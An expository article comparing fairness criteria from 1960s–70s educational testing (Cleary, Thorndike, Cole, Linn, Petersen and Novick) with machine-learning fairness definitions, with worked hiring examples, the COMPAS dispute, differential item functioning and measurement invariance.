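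In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) prove that, for a wide range of fairness measures, the best combinations of fairness and benefit to the decision-maker always come from separate thresholds for each group on the probability of success. Some of these are upper limits, above which the institution rejects people. In the example, the employer could lower group a's positive predictive value to group b's 0.60 by rejecting about 333 of group a's 400 best applicants while keeping everyone who scored 0.5. That would be hard to justify, and the employer has a better option. It can hire only 50 of the 300 people in group b who scored 0.5, which raises that group's value to 0.77, the same as group a's, without reducing the employer's benefit.

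Their result also makes the legal ban harder to apply. Wilms and Heitz give an example of a model that never received the protected attribute but, when trained to be fair between groups, still applied different thresholds to them. A regulator who checked only whether the employer had used two cutoffs would find a single cutoff and miss this difference.

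## Fairness criteria from testing and from machine learning in one notation

An employer that moves a threshold to close one gap between groups often widens another, and fairness criteria differ mainly in which gap they rule out. Machine-learning researchers have proposed dozens of criteria, which *Classification* sorts into three families. Each family is a statement about A, Y and either the score R or the decision D. The last two columns give the rates from the hiring trial.

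| Criterion | For the score | For the decision | Rates that must match | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | R ⊥ A | D ⊥ A | Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Separation | R ⊥ A given Y | D ⊥ A given Y | True and false positive rates | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.80, 0.20 |
| Sufficiency | Y ⊥ A given R | Y ⊥ A given D | Positive and negative predictive values | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.63, 0.90 |

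The negative predictive value is the share of rejected people who would have failed, here 400 of 500 in group a and 560 of 620 in group b. The hiring test therefore satisfies separation and fails the other two criteria. Many papers use other names, such as demographic parity for independence and equalized odds for separation.

Independence treats every group as having an equal claim to the jobs, whatever its members' outcomes, so it requires an employer to hire the same share of each group. An employer can meet this requirement while choosing carefully in group a and carelessly in group b. Group b's recruits will then do worse on average, which creates a bad record for the whole group. Separation lets selection rates differ where outcomes differ, but people with the same outcome must have the same chance of selection, whatever their group. It depends on Y being a good measure of merit, so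 errors in Y carry over into it. Sufficiency requires that once the employer knows a person's score or decision, also knowing the person's group does not improve the prediction of success.

### The testing criteria of 1966 to 1976

In the shared notation, Guion's 1966 definition requires two applicants with the same P(Y = 1 | X) to have the same chance of D = 1. It compares individuals and doesn't use A. In 2012, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a related machine-learning criterion, individual fairness, which requires similar treatment of similar people. In *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) formalize it by requiring two people's predictions to differ by at most a constant times the distance between their features. The difficulty is choosing how to measure that distance. Guion in effect chose the difference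 in success probability, so Hutchinson and Mitchell treat his definition as a special case of individual fairness.

The testing criteria that followed mostly compare groups. Thorndike proposed in 1971 that a group's selection rate should be proportional to its success rate, so that

P(D = 1 | A = a) / P(Y = 1 | A = a)

is the same for every group. In the trial the test selects 500 people from group a, which has 500 capable members, a ratio of 1.00. It selects 380 from group b, which has 300, a ratio of 1.27. By Thorndike's standard the test favors group b, although the same decisions violate the four-fifths rule to group b's disadvantage.

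Thorndike's ratio doesn't depend on which members of a group are selected. A test that selected 300 members of group b, none of whom could do the job, would have a perfect ratio of 1.00. Cole, in *Bias in Selection*, kept Thorndike's concern for the applicant but required that people who would succeed have the same chance of selection in every group, so P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) must be equal. Hardt and colleagues proposed the same condition in 2016 under the name equality of opportunity. Exchanging D and Y gives equal P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a), which machine-learning researchers call predictive parity. Robert Linn described this condition in 1973 without recommending it.

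In 1971, Hillel Einhorn and Alan Bass proposed a criterion based on the employer's risk. The employer chooses the minimum probability of success it will accept in a recruit, say 70 percent, and sets each group's threshold t_a at the score where that probability is reached. P(Y = 1 | R = t_a, A = a) is then equal across groups. Linn's condition is easy to confuse with this one, but it averages over everyone selected. In the three-score example, the employer who hired everyone with a score of at least 0.5 satisfies Einhorn and Bass's criterion, because half of the people at the threshold succeed in each group, but fails Linn's condition, because the positive predictive values are 0.77 and 0.60.

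In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick paired Cole's condition with an equal chance of rejection for people who would fail, which gives separation for the decision. They also paired Linn's condition with an equal failure rate among rejected people, which gives sufficiency for the decision.

| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | Machine-learning counterpart | Trial, group a | Trial, group b |
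|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guion (1966) | Chance of D = 1 for people with the same P(Y = 1 given X) | Individual fairness, as a special case | Needs X | Needs X |
| Einhorn and Bass (1971) | P(Y = 1 given R = t_a) | Sufficiency, at the threshold only | Needs R | Needs R |
| Thorndike (1971) | P(D = 1) / P(Y = 1) | None | 1.00 | 1.27 |
| Cole (1973) | P(D = 1 given Y = 1) | Equality of opportunity | 0.80 | 0.80 |
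| Linn (1973) | P(Y = 1 given D = 1) | Predictive parity | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Petersen and Novick (1976) | P(D = 1 given Y = 1) and P(D = 0 given Y = 0) | Separation | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.80 |
| Petersen and Novick (1976) | P(Y = 1 given D = 1) and P(Y = 0 given D = 0) | Sufficiency | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.63, 0.90 |

The names of the criteria are an unreliable guide to their definitions, and writing out the probabilities can reveal errors. Lewis (1979), in *A Comparison of Three Models for Determining Test Fairness*, credits Darlington with Cole's condition and Einhorn and Bass with Linn's. Hutchinson and Mitchell at one point label Petersen and Novick's separation condition "sufficiency", though their table labels it correctly. Benítez-Peña and colleagues' formula for predictive parity conditions on Y = 1, which makes it equality of opportunity.

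The choice of criterion can matter a great deal. Cole constructed a hypothetical case in which 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. The same regression line fits both groups, but 31 percent of the minority applicants and 50 percent of the majority applicants would succeed.

| Criterion | Minority applicants selected | Majority applicants selected |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary, or Einhorn and Bass | 4.5% | 23.9% |
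| Thorndike | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| Cole | 16.4% | 20.9% |
| Darlington, with half a point added for minority applicants | 20.0% | 20.0% |

In one of Cole's cases, minority applicants who would succeed have about an 11 percent chance of a place under Cleary's criterion, and majority applicants who would succeed have about 36 percent. Under Cole's criterion, both have 32 percent. In another of her cases, where the test predicts less well for the minority, Cleary's criterion and that of Einhorn and Bass admit no minority applicants, though 16 percent of them would succeed. With a weak test, predicted success is rarely far from the group's average, so almost nobody in a low-scoring group reaches the required level. Cole thought the institution should bear the loss caused by its weak test, and that the loss was modest. In the two cases where it was largest, moving from Einhorn and Bass's criterion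 to hers lowered the success rate among those selected from 88 to 81 percent in one and from 81 to 75 percent in the other.

### Darlington's four correlations

Darlington's 1971 comparison used three correlations: ρ_AY between group and outcome, ρ_RY between score and outcome, and ρ_AR between group and score, with group A coded as a number. Given the first two, each criterion sets the value of ρ_AR at which the test is fair.

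Cleary's criterion requires that group membership add nothing to a linear prediction of Y from R. This holds when the partial correlation of A and Y given R is zero, which means ρ_AY − ρ_AR × ρ_RY = 0, or ρ_AR = ρ_AY / ρ_RY. Exchanging R and Y gives a criterion like separation, ρ_AR = ρ_AY × ρ_RY. Darlington expressed Thorndike's criterion as ρ_AR = ρ_AY and also listed the requirement that ρ_AR = 0. The table gives the value of ρ_AR that each criterion requires when ρ_AY is 0.2.

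| Version | Fair value of ρ_AR | If ρ_RY = 0.1 | If ρ_RY = 0.5 | If ρ_RY = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleary | ρ_AY / ρ_RY | 2.0 (impossible) | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Thorndike | ρ_AY | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Separation | ρ_AY × ρ_RY | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Zero correlation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a test of ordinary quality, ρ_RY = 0.5, the four versions require correlations between group and score of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, so no test can satisfy two of them. As the test gets worse, Cleary's version permits a larger difference between the groups' scores and the separation version a smaller one. If ρ_RY is below 0.2, Cleary's version requires a correlation above 1, which is impossible. The first three versions agree only if the test predicts perfectly or group and outcome are uncorrelated.

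Thorndike's value is the geometric mean of the values above and below it, since √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2. Darlington recognized it as a compromise and warned that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody". Hutchinson and Mitchell nevertheless suggest that machine-learning researchers study compromises, and they write a family of them as ρ_AR = ρ_AY × ρ_RY^λ. Setting λ to −1, 0 and 1 gives the first three versions.

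The trial fits the separation version. With the decision D in place of the score, the correlation is 0.20 between A and Y, 0.59 between D and Y, and 0.12 between A and D. The third correlation equals the product of the first two, 0.20 × 0.59. The equality is exact, apart from rounding, because Y has only two values.

A condition on correlations is generally equivalent to a conditional independence only when A, R and Y are jointly normal, that is, when they follow a three-dimensional bell curve. In that case, Cleary's version is equivalent to sufficiency, the separation version to separation, and zero correlation to independence. A variable with two groups can't follow a bell curve, so for most real comparisons the match is approximate.

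Sufficiency can hold while Cleary's criterion fails. Suppose that in both groups the success rate is 10 percent among people who score 10, 20 percent among those who score 20 and 60 percent among those who score 30. In group a, 40 percent of people score 10, 20 percent score 20 and 40 percent score 30. In group b the shares are 10, 80 and 10 percent. Both groups average 20 points, but 32 percent of group a and 23 percent of group b succeed. If the groups are the same size, a straight line fitted to everyone predicts an average of 27.5 percent for both, which is too low for group a and too high for group b. *Classification* states that Cleary's condition follows from sufficiency, but Hutchinson and Mitchell say that it need not, and this example supports them.

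The two works also differ on Thorndike's correlation. *Classification* lists it as a weaker form of sufficiency, while Hutchinson and Mitchell list no counterpart for it in their table. The fair values support the second view. A weaker form of sufficiency would have to hold whenever sufficiency does, but in the jointly normal case the fair value is 0.4 under sufficiency and 0.2 under Thorndike's version.

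### Why the criteria conflict

The conflict between separation and sufficiency follows from a formula for the positive predictive value (PPV). Let p be a group's base rate, TPR its true positive rate and FPR its false positive rate. The selected people who succeed make up TPR × p of the group, and the selected people who fail make up FPR × (1 − p), so

PPV = TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

In the trial, the share of selected people who are capable is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) = 0.80 for group a and 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) = 0.63 for group b. The test selects capable people at the same rate in both groups, and it also selects incapable people at the same rate in both. But a smaller proportion of group b is capable, so a larger share of the people selected from it are incapable.

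If two groups have the same TPR and FPR but different base rates, a predictive value can be equal across the groups only if one of the two rates in its formula is zero. With an FPR of zero, everyone selected succeeds and the PPV is 1 in both groups. But unless the test also selects every capable person, the negative predictive values will differ, because the group with the higher base rate will have a higher proportion of capable people among its rejected members. Separation and sufficiency can therefore both hold for a decision only if the base rates are equal or the test makes no mistakes, leaving aside a test that is wrong about everyone.

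Cole's condition is only half of separation and Linn's is only half of sufficiency, and the two can hold together. Thorndike's ratio equals TPR / PPV, so any two of the three conditions imply the third. Suppose the employer improves the test so that it passes 60 incapable members of group b instead of 140, with everything else unchanged. Group b's PPV rises to 240/300 = 0.80 and its ratio falls to 300/300 = 1.00, both equal to group a's, so all three testing criteria are satisfied. However, the false positive rate is now 9 percent in group b and 20 percent in group a, so separation fails. The selection rates also differ, at 0.30 in group b and 0.50 in group a.

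Equal true positive and true negative rates across groups do not require equal base rates. In the trial, both rates are 0.80 in both groups, while the base rates are 0.5 and 0.3. Petersen and Novick argued against requiring equal true positive and true negative rates because they thought this would also require equal base rates, an error that Hutchinson and Mitchell noticed. Petersen and Novick's practical doubt was better founded, since a decision rarely has these equal rates by chance.

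Independence also conflicts with the other two criteria. A group's selection rate is FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p, which in the trial is 0.2 + 0.6p. Under separation, groups with different base rates will therefore have different selection rates unless TPR = FPR, which would make the test useless. Independence and sufficiency can both hold only if the groups have the same base rate, because the same share of each group has each score and people with the same score succeed equally often.

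The conflict between independence and separation depends on Y having only two values. *Classification* gives a counterexample with three values, from Shira Mitchell and Jackie Shadlen. Suppose supervisors rate workers poor, fair or good, and a test selects 20, 50 and 80 percent of them, respectively, in both groups. In group a, 20 percent are poor, 60 percent fair and 20 percent good, and in group b the shares are 40, 20 and 40 percent. The test selects half of each group, so it satisfies independence as well as separation, although the groups' ratings differ and the test is useful.

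### When one criterion is about the score and the other about the decision

These proofs apply when both criteria refer to the same quantity. Independence and separation carry over from the score to the decision if the same threshold applies to everyone. For separation, if people with the same outcome have the same distribution of scores in both groups, the same share of them is above any threshold in each group. Sufficiency doesn't carry over, as the three-score example showed. A decision can also satisfy a criterion that the underlying score fails. Suppose the trial's decisions came from these calibrated scores, with a threshold of 0.5.

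| Score | Group a | Of whom succeed | Group b | Of whom succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 300 | 270 | 30 | 27 |
| 0.7 | 150 | 105 | 190 | 133 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 160 | 80 |
| 0.3 | 260 | 78 | 80 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 20 | 180 | 18 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 2 | 360 | 18 |

Hiring everyone with a score of at least 0.5 gives exactly the trial's counts: 400 successes among 500 hires in group a and 240 among 380 in group b. The score satisfies sufficiency and the decision satisfies separation, even though the base rates differ. A vendor could truthfully report both results, but an auditor who knew only the theorem might suspect an error.

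This agreement is fragile. At a threshold of 0.7 the true positive rates become 75 percent in group a and 53 percent in group b. For the score as a whole the conflict remains, as Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in 2016. If a score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p. Let s₁ be the average score of members who succeed and s₀ the average of those who fail. Then

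p = p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀

If s₁ and s₀ are the same in two groups, this equation gives the same p for both, unless prediction is perfect (s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0). In the table, 80 percent of the people who succeed in each group get a job, but their average score is 0.71 in group a and 0.56 in group b.

Reducing the truth to a yes or no has a similar effect. *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, 2008) considers a test that measures a continuous ability equally well in two groups, so that people of equal ability have the same distribution of scores. Such a test generally has unequal error rates if the groups differ in average ability. Suppose a suitable applicant has either adequate ability, with a 70 percent chance of passing, or high ability, with a 90 percent chance. If group a has 200 adequate and 300 high applicants, its true positive rate is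 410/500 = 82 percent. If group b has 240 and 60, its rate is 222/300 = 74 percent. Separation holds for ability but fails for suitability, because a larger share of group a's suitable applicants have high ability.

Borsboom and colleagues prove that when ability is normally distributed with the same variance in both groups and the same threshold applies to everyone, the group with the higher average has the higher true positive rate and positive predictive value, while the other group has the higher true negative rate and negative predictive value. They conclude that an institution can equalize these rates only by using different thresholds, which many people consider unfair in itself. Unequal true positive rates are therefore not by themselves evidence of a badly built test.

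### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants in Broward County. The score runs from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted anyone with 5 or more as "higher risk". In the shared notation, D = 1 means a defendant was labeled higher risk and Y = 1 means they were arrested again within two years, so a false positive is someone labeled higher risk who was not arrested again within that time.

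| Rate | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again (base rate) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Higher-risk label among those not arrested again | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Lower-risk label among those arrested again | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Arrested again among those labeled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica objected to the differences in the two middle rows, which are the two parts of separation. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have the higher-risk label. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied by citing predictive parity (the last row) and calibration, with evidence that a given score meant about the same risk of arrest in both groups. Both criteria are forms of sufficiency. Each side's figures were correct, but they measured different properties.

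Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, showed the same year how the two are connected. Solving the formula for PPV gives

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

If the label had had a PPV of 61 percent and a true positive rate of 63 percent for both groups, the false positive rate would still have been 43 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants. Most of ProPublica's gap therefore follows from the different base rates. This doesn't make the gap harmless to defendants, and the base rates are based on arrests rather than crimes.

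The mathematics doesn't completely excuse Northpointe either. The formula shows that nobody could have equalized the error rates while keeping both the PPV and the true positive rate equal. But a calibrated score can have equal error rates at some cutoff, as the six-score table shows. COMPAS had unequal error rates at the cutoff of 5. A court most concerned about wrongly jailing people could have used a different cutoff, but would then have had to defend the extra releases.

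### Why testing researchers stopped looking for one criterion

The testing researchers Richard Sawyer, Nancy Cole and James Cole had described this conflict 40 years earlier, in the special journal issue of March 1976. They showed that selecting the people most likely to succeed does not give capable members of every group the same chance of being selected, and that equalizing that chance leads to fewer successes. Soon afterwards, work on new definitions of fairness nearly stopped. In 2001, Nancy Cole and Michael Zieky wrote that decades of research had produced no analysis that could show unequivocally whether a test was fair.

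One cause was that the criteria contradicted one another, and proving more theorems could not settle which to drop. Novick and Petersen complained that the debate had also hidden the real question, on what rational basis institutions should compensate disadvantaged people. Every criterion that used Y also depended on an outcome that might be biased. Test publishers turned to bias in individual questions, which they could study by comparing each answer with the score on the whole test, without needing an outside outcome. Hutchinson and Mitchell add that the research had lost touch with what courts, politicians and the public needed.

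One reply was that the choice is a matter of values. Linn wrote in 1976 that the models already contained values, and that researchers should discuss those values openly. John Hunter and Frank Schmidt compared three ethical positions the same year. An "unqualified individualist" selects the people with the best predicted performance and uses any information that improves the prediction, including race. A "qualified individualist" does the same but refuses to use race. A supporter of quotas gives each group a fixed share of the places. In the earlier college example, where the groups have different regression lines, the unqualified individualist would require scores of 567 from group a and 633 from group b, and the qualified individualist would require 600 from everyone. Hunter and Schmidt conceded, according to Lewis, that they could not agree on a definition themselves.

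Lewis, who worked for the US Federal Aviation Administration, reached a similar conclusion by experiment. The agency needed to know if its training program for air traffic controllers was fair under the new federal guidelines. She simulated 100 samples of 1,000 people, randomly assigned 100 people in each sample to a minority, and applied Thorndike's, Cole's and Linn's conditions. She found that all three worked about equally well for identifying the test as fair, so she saw no statistical reason to prefer one and left the choice to the agency's goals. But both groups came from the same population, so the experiment could not show how the conditions conflict when groups differ, for instance in their base rates or in how well the test predicts their outcomes.

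Mathematics can still narrow the choice of criterion. Someone who believes that capable applicants deserve equal chances has no reason to adopt Thorndike's ratio, because an employer can satisfy it by hiring the wrong people. The same objection applies to independence on its own. Values are needed to decide between Cole's condition, which protects capable applicants, and Linn's, which gives the employer equally reliable recruits from each group. *Classification* suggests using the criteria more modestly, by treating a failure as a reason to investigate rather than imposing the criterion as a constraint. Unequal error rates, for example, show which groups the test's mistakes harm most.

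Petersen and Novick responded by dropping parity criteria and maximizing expected utility. Petersen (1976) developed the method in *An Expected Utility Model for "Optimal" Selection*. An institution assigns a value to each kind of right and wrong decision, possibly with different values for different groups, and then selects the people who add the most expected utility. Darlington had proposed a similar method in 1971, in which the institution decides how many points of performance it would give up to select a member of a particular group, and adds them to that group's predicted performance.

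The advantage is that the value judgments become visible. Suppose the employer with the six-score table gains as much from a good hire as it loses from a bad one, so its threshold is 0.5. If it lowers group b's threshold to 0.3, it hires 80 more people, of whom 24 succeed and 56 fail. By the formula c / (c + g), this is the best policy only if a good hire from group b is worth about 2.3 times as much as one from group a. The employer may have good reasons for that figure, such as a history of excluding group b, and critics can dispute it directly. A rule requiring equal selection rates also implies a relative value for good hires from the two groups, but the rule can be applied without stating that value.

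The method has its own weaknesses. The institution usually supplies the values, so the method can be open to Cole's objection to Cleary's criterion, that it served the selecting institution and left out the applicant. If the values differed by race, US law would forbid an employer to act on them by using different cutoffs. The calculation also usually adds up values person by person, so the value of one hire doesn't depend on how the employer treated everyone else. An applicant may object that capable people in her group had half the chance of being hired that capable people in another group had, but the sum leaves out this comparison unless someone adds a separate term for it.

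## Where the match between testing and machine learning breaks down

A, Y, R and D are enough to state every criterion compared so far, but few of the people who proposed those criteria used these letters. The table includes a recent comparison of the two fields from the testing side, *Fairness Issues and Evaluation in Psychometrics and AI/ML* (2026), which appeared in the journal *Psychometrika*. (Psychometrics is the science of measuring abilities and other mental traits.)

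| Work | Group | Score | Decision | Outcome or ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darlington (1971) | C | X | None | Y |
| Petersen and Novick (1976) | π | X | X at or above x* | Y |
| Borsboom and colleagues (2008) | G | X | A, for "accepted" | θ, with S for "suitable" |
| Hardt and colleagues (2016) | A | R | Ŷ | Y |
| Chouldechova | R, for race | S | S above a cutoff | Y |
| Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) | A | R | D | Y |
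| *Fairness Issues and Evaluation in Psychometrics and AI/ML* (2026) | G | X | R | Y |

R stands for a score, a decision or a defendant's race, depending on the author. Testing researchers use X for the test score, while machine-learning papers use it for the features that go into a score. Borsboom and colleagues write p(A | S) for the true positive rate, but a reader used to Chouldechova's S and Hardt's A would take it as the chance that a person with a given score belongs to a given group. Notation still varies in papers from 2026. They use A, S, G or Z for the group, and Zhang and colleagues, who study the decisions people deserve, use Y for the decision an employer actually made.

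Even careful people make mistakes when translating between these systems. In their list of testing criteria, Hutchinson and Mitchell write Cleary's condition with ρ_AX on the left and ρ_RY on the right. The X is left over from Darlington and should be R in their own notation. They also mislabel Petersen and Novick's separation condition as sufficiency, but they give the correct formula, A ⊥ D | Y, so a reader who checks the symbols will notice the error.

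### One name for two conditions

Mismatched names cause more trouble than mismatched symbols, because readers can mistake a wrong name for a finding. *Fairness Issues and Evaluation in Psychometrics and AI/ML* defines "equal opportunity" as equal false positive rates. Hardt and colleagues, who introduced the similar term "equality of opportunity", defined it by true positive rates. Suppose the hiring test selected only 150 of group b's 300 capable applicants instead of 240, and still selected 140 of the 700 others. The false positive rate would be 20 percent in both groups, so the test would meet the *Psychometrika* paper's definition. But it would select 80 percent of the capable people in group a and only 50 percent of those in group b, a gap that Hardt and colleagues' definition was meant to rule out.

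The slip may come from a change in what counts as "positive". In hiring, D = 1 is the result the applicant wants, but in the COMPAS data it is a higher-risk label, and the people with a claim to a good result are those who were not arrested again. Their chance of a lower-risk label is one minus the false positive rate, or 55 percent for Black defendants and 76 percent for white defendants. Equal false positive rates therefore do express the idea behind equality of opportunity for a risk score, but not for hiring, which is the article's example.

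"Calibration" has a similar problem. The same article defines it as P(R = 1 | G) = P(Y = 1 | G), where R is the decision, so each group's selection rate must equal its base rate. The earlier three-score example was calibrated by group in the usual sense, but it would fail this condition because the employer hired 60 percent of group a and 40 percent of group b, while their base rates were 50 and 30 percent. The article equates its condition with Thorndike's, which is looser. Thorndike required only that the ratio of selections to successes be the same in each group, and that ratio could be a half.

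Testing researchers also use many terms. Johnson counted 55 types of measurement equivalence in the literature. Borsboom and colleagues use "selection bias" to mean that a test's accuracy differs between groups, whereas most statisticians use it to mean that a sample doesn't represent its population.

### The dispute over what maps "trivially"

Reconciling the two fields' notation and terminology takes only patience. It is harder to determine whether they measure the same things. Hutchinson and Mitchell conclude that, because a test works like a simple model, much of the mathematics is directly comparable and many ideas from the older work on testing "trivially map" onto machine learning.

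*Fairness Issues and Evaluation in Psychometrics and AI/ML* objects that this comparison covers only the last step of testing, in which an institution uses scores to make decisions. Before that, a publisher samples questions from everything the test could ask, and someone administers and scores the test. Each step can be unfair. For example, a test of mathematical ability may partly measure reading speed. The property a test is meant to measure is called its construct, and a test has construct validity if the evidence supports interpreting its scores as measures of that property.

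The article's best example is the scoring rule that the SAT used until 2016, which took off a fraction of a point for each wrong answer, or a quarter of a point on questions with five options. Suppose two students can each rule out two of the five options on the same 12 questions. One leaves them blank and gets nothing. The other guesses, which is worth 1/3 − 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6 of a point per question, and gains 2 points on average. The students know the same mathematics and differ only in their willingness to take a risk. According to the article, the College Board dropped the rule partly because disadvantaged students were more cautious about guessing. But it argues that the rule would have been unfair even if every group had been equally cautious, and however well caution predicted college grades, because the SAT was never meant to measure caution. If the groups had been equally cautious,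 comparing them would not have revealed the problem.

The criticism is right about this gap but describes Hutchinson and Mitchell's position too broadly. They wrote that "many of the underlying ideas" carry over, and they list the study of biased test questions as something machine learning lacks. The objection also has less force when the target is itself the outcome of interest, not a measure of some underlying construct. A bank that wants to predict repayment can look up who repaid. The objection applies more strongly when the recorded target stands in for something else, as spending did for illness in the hospital software.

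### Bias in a single question

Test publishers look for trouble in individual questions with a method called differential item functioning, or DIF. Cleary and Thomas Hilton studied how race and socioeconomic level interacted with particular questions in 1968, and Janice Scheuneman gave the usual definition in 1979. A question is unbiased if people of the same ability have the same chance of answering it correctly, whatever group they belong to. With I = 1 for a correct answer and θ (theta) for ability,

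P(I = 1 | θ, A = a) = P(I = 1 | θ, A = b) for every θ

Nobody can observe θ, so analysts usually match people on their total test score. Suppose question 17 of the hiring test describes a pulley on a sailing boat. The table sorts the 2,000 applicants into three score bands. (A real analysis would normally use each score separately.)

| Total score | Group a, right | Group a, wrong | Group b, right | Group b, wrong |
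|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–14 | 40 | 60 | 50 | 150 |
| 15–24 | 240 | 160 | 180 | 240 |
| 25–40 | 375 | 125 | 228 | 152 |

In the top band, group a's odds of a right answer are 375 to 125, or 3, and group b's are 228 to 152, or 1.5. The odds ratio is therefore 2, and it is also 2 in the other bands. Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel devised a way to combine such ratios for medical research in 1959, and testing researchers adopted it in the 1980s. With n for the number of people in a band,

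odds ratio = (sum over bands of a right × b wrong / n) / (sum over bands of a wrong × b right / n)

The three bands give (20 + 70.2 + 64.8) / (10 + 35.1 + 32.4) = 155.0 / 77.5 = 2.0. A ratio of 1 would mean no DIF. The Educational Testing Service multiplies the natural logarithm of the ratio by −2.35, which gives −1.6 here. It classes a question as showing large DIF if the absolute value of the result is at least 1.5 and significantly more than 1, and Question 17 meets both conditions.

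Without matching, a comparison of right answers would flag the wrong questions. Suppose that on question 18, 10 percent of the bottom band, 50 percent of the middle band and 90 percent of the top band answer correctly in both groups. Then 66 percent of group a and 57 percent of group b get it right, only because more of group a is in the top band. The odds ratio after matching is 1 because the two groups do equally well within each band.

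A flag is a reason to look at the question, but the statistics don't show what is wrong with it. If group b knows less about boats, the employer should take the boat out of the question. If question 17 instead asked how to read a micrometer, the gap might reflect a skill that machinists need and that group b's schools didn't teach, and removing the question would make the test worse. One question rarely matters much. At equal scores, the average member of group b loses about 0.16 points on question 17. Ten such questions would take away 1.6 points, and the averages of the two groups are only about 2.4 points apart.

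The odds ratio is an average, so it can be near 1 for a question that favors group a among weak applicants and group b among strong ones. Logistic regression, which Hariharan Swaminathan and Jane Rogers proposed for this purpose in 1990, can detect such a question by testing whether the gap between the groups changes with the score. Matching on the total score is a more serious weakness. If all forty questions were harder for group b than for equally able members of group a, and by the same amount, group b's totals would fall. The analyst would then match members of group b with less able members of group a, and no question would stand out.

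### Why DIF is not separation

Hutchinson and Mitchell write the DIF condition as A ⊥ I | Y, using the same letter Y that they use for the target variable. The condition has the same form as separation (D ⊥ A | Y) applied to a single question, but in DIF, Y is ability at the time of the test, while in an analysis of hiring decisions it is a rating that a supervisor wrote a year later.

Conditioning on Y instead of skill can change the conclusion. Suppose that in both groups, 90 percent of highly skilled applicants and 50 percent of the others answer a question correctly, so the question has no DIF. Suppose also that supervisors hold group b to a higher standard, so that among workers rated satisfactory (Y = 1), 60 percent are highly skilled in group a and 80 percent in group b. Then 74 percent of these workers in group a and 82 percent in group b answered the question correctly. Someone who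 conditioned on Y would conclude that the question favors group b, although only the ratings are biased.

Testing researchers argued in the 1970s about using a proxy in place of ability. Darlington justified his version of separation by saying that ability affects how people do on a test. Hunter and Schmidt replied that researchers usually have only a proxy for ability, such as college grades four years later, and that those grades cannot cause the result of an earlier entrance exam.

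*Fairness Issues and Evaluation in Psychometrics and AI/ML* therefore does not draw a strict parallel between DIF and separation, even though both are conditional independences. It adds that an answer to a question is part of the total score used for matching, whereas an employer decides before anyone knows Y. DIF analysis looks for bias inside the test and needs no later outcome, so it avoids the problems of a bad target but cannot show whether the test serves its purpose. Duke Power could have used tests free of DIF and still had no evidence that the scores were related to the work.

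### Measurement invariance

The same requirement for a whole test is called measurement invariance. A score is measurement invariant if, among people with the same ability, its distribution is the same in every group, or R ⊥ A | θ. In a common model,

R = τ + λθ + ε

Here τ is the average score of someone with θ = 0, λ is the number of points that one unit of ability adds, and ε is luck. The test is invariant if τ, λ and the spread of ε are the same in both groups. Suppose τ is 23 and λ is 6 in group a. If τ is 21 in group b, its members average two points less than equally able members of group a. If instead λ is 5 in group b, an applicant with θ = 2 averages 33 points instead of 35, and one with θ = −2 averages 13 instead of 11. A larger spread of ε in group b would leave the averages equal but make its scores less reliable.

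Many psychologists have treated this property as interchangeable with Cleary's criterion, which requires one regression line to predict the outcome for both groups. Roger Millsap proved in 1997 that, outside a few unusual cases, a test cannot satisfy both if the groups differ in ability. In the Linn and Werts example from the discussion of the SAT, a test is biased in favor of group b by Cleary's criterion although it measures both groups equally well. A publisher could make the regression lines coincide, and so remove this "bias", by adding questions that lower the scores of everyone in group b by 25 points relative to equally able members of group a.

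Borsboom and colleagues take cases like this as a reason to define test bias by measurement invariance. They add that Cleary's criterion depends on which outcome a researcher picks and when she measures it, and neither choice has an obvious right answer. An admissions office might reasonably disagree, because it needs to predict grades, which it can observe, and an invariant test may still predict them too high for one group. Like DIF analysis, checking for measurement invariance also can't distinguish a handicap spread evenly over every question from a real difference in ability.

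### Equal measurement with unequal accuracy

Borsboom and colleagues call equal true positive rates, true negative rates and predictive values "selection invariance", and report that several colleagues expected measurement invariance to guarantee it. The earlier example of applicants with adequate and high ability showed why it doesn't. People of equal ability had the same chance of passing, but more of group a's suitable applicants had high ability. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which combining the levels produces a relation that is absent at each one.

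The groups need not differ in average ability. Suppose ability follows a bell curve in both groups, with the average at the level the job requires and a standard deviation of 1 in group a and 2 in group b. Luck has a standard deviation of 1. Half of each group is suitable, and the test selects half of each group.

| Rate | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% |
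| True positive rate | 75% | 85% |
| True negative rate | 75% | 85% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 85% |
| Negative predictive value | 75% | 85% |

More members of group a are close to the required level, where a little luck changes the result, so the test makes more mistakes about them.

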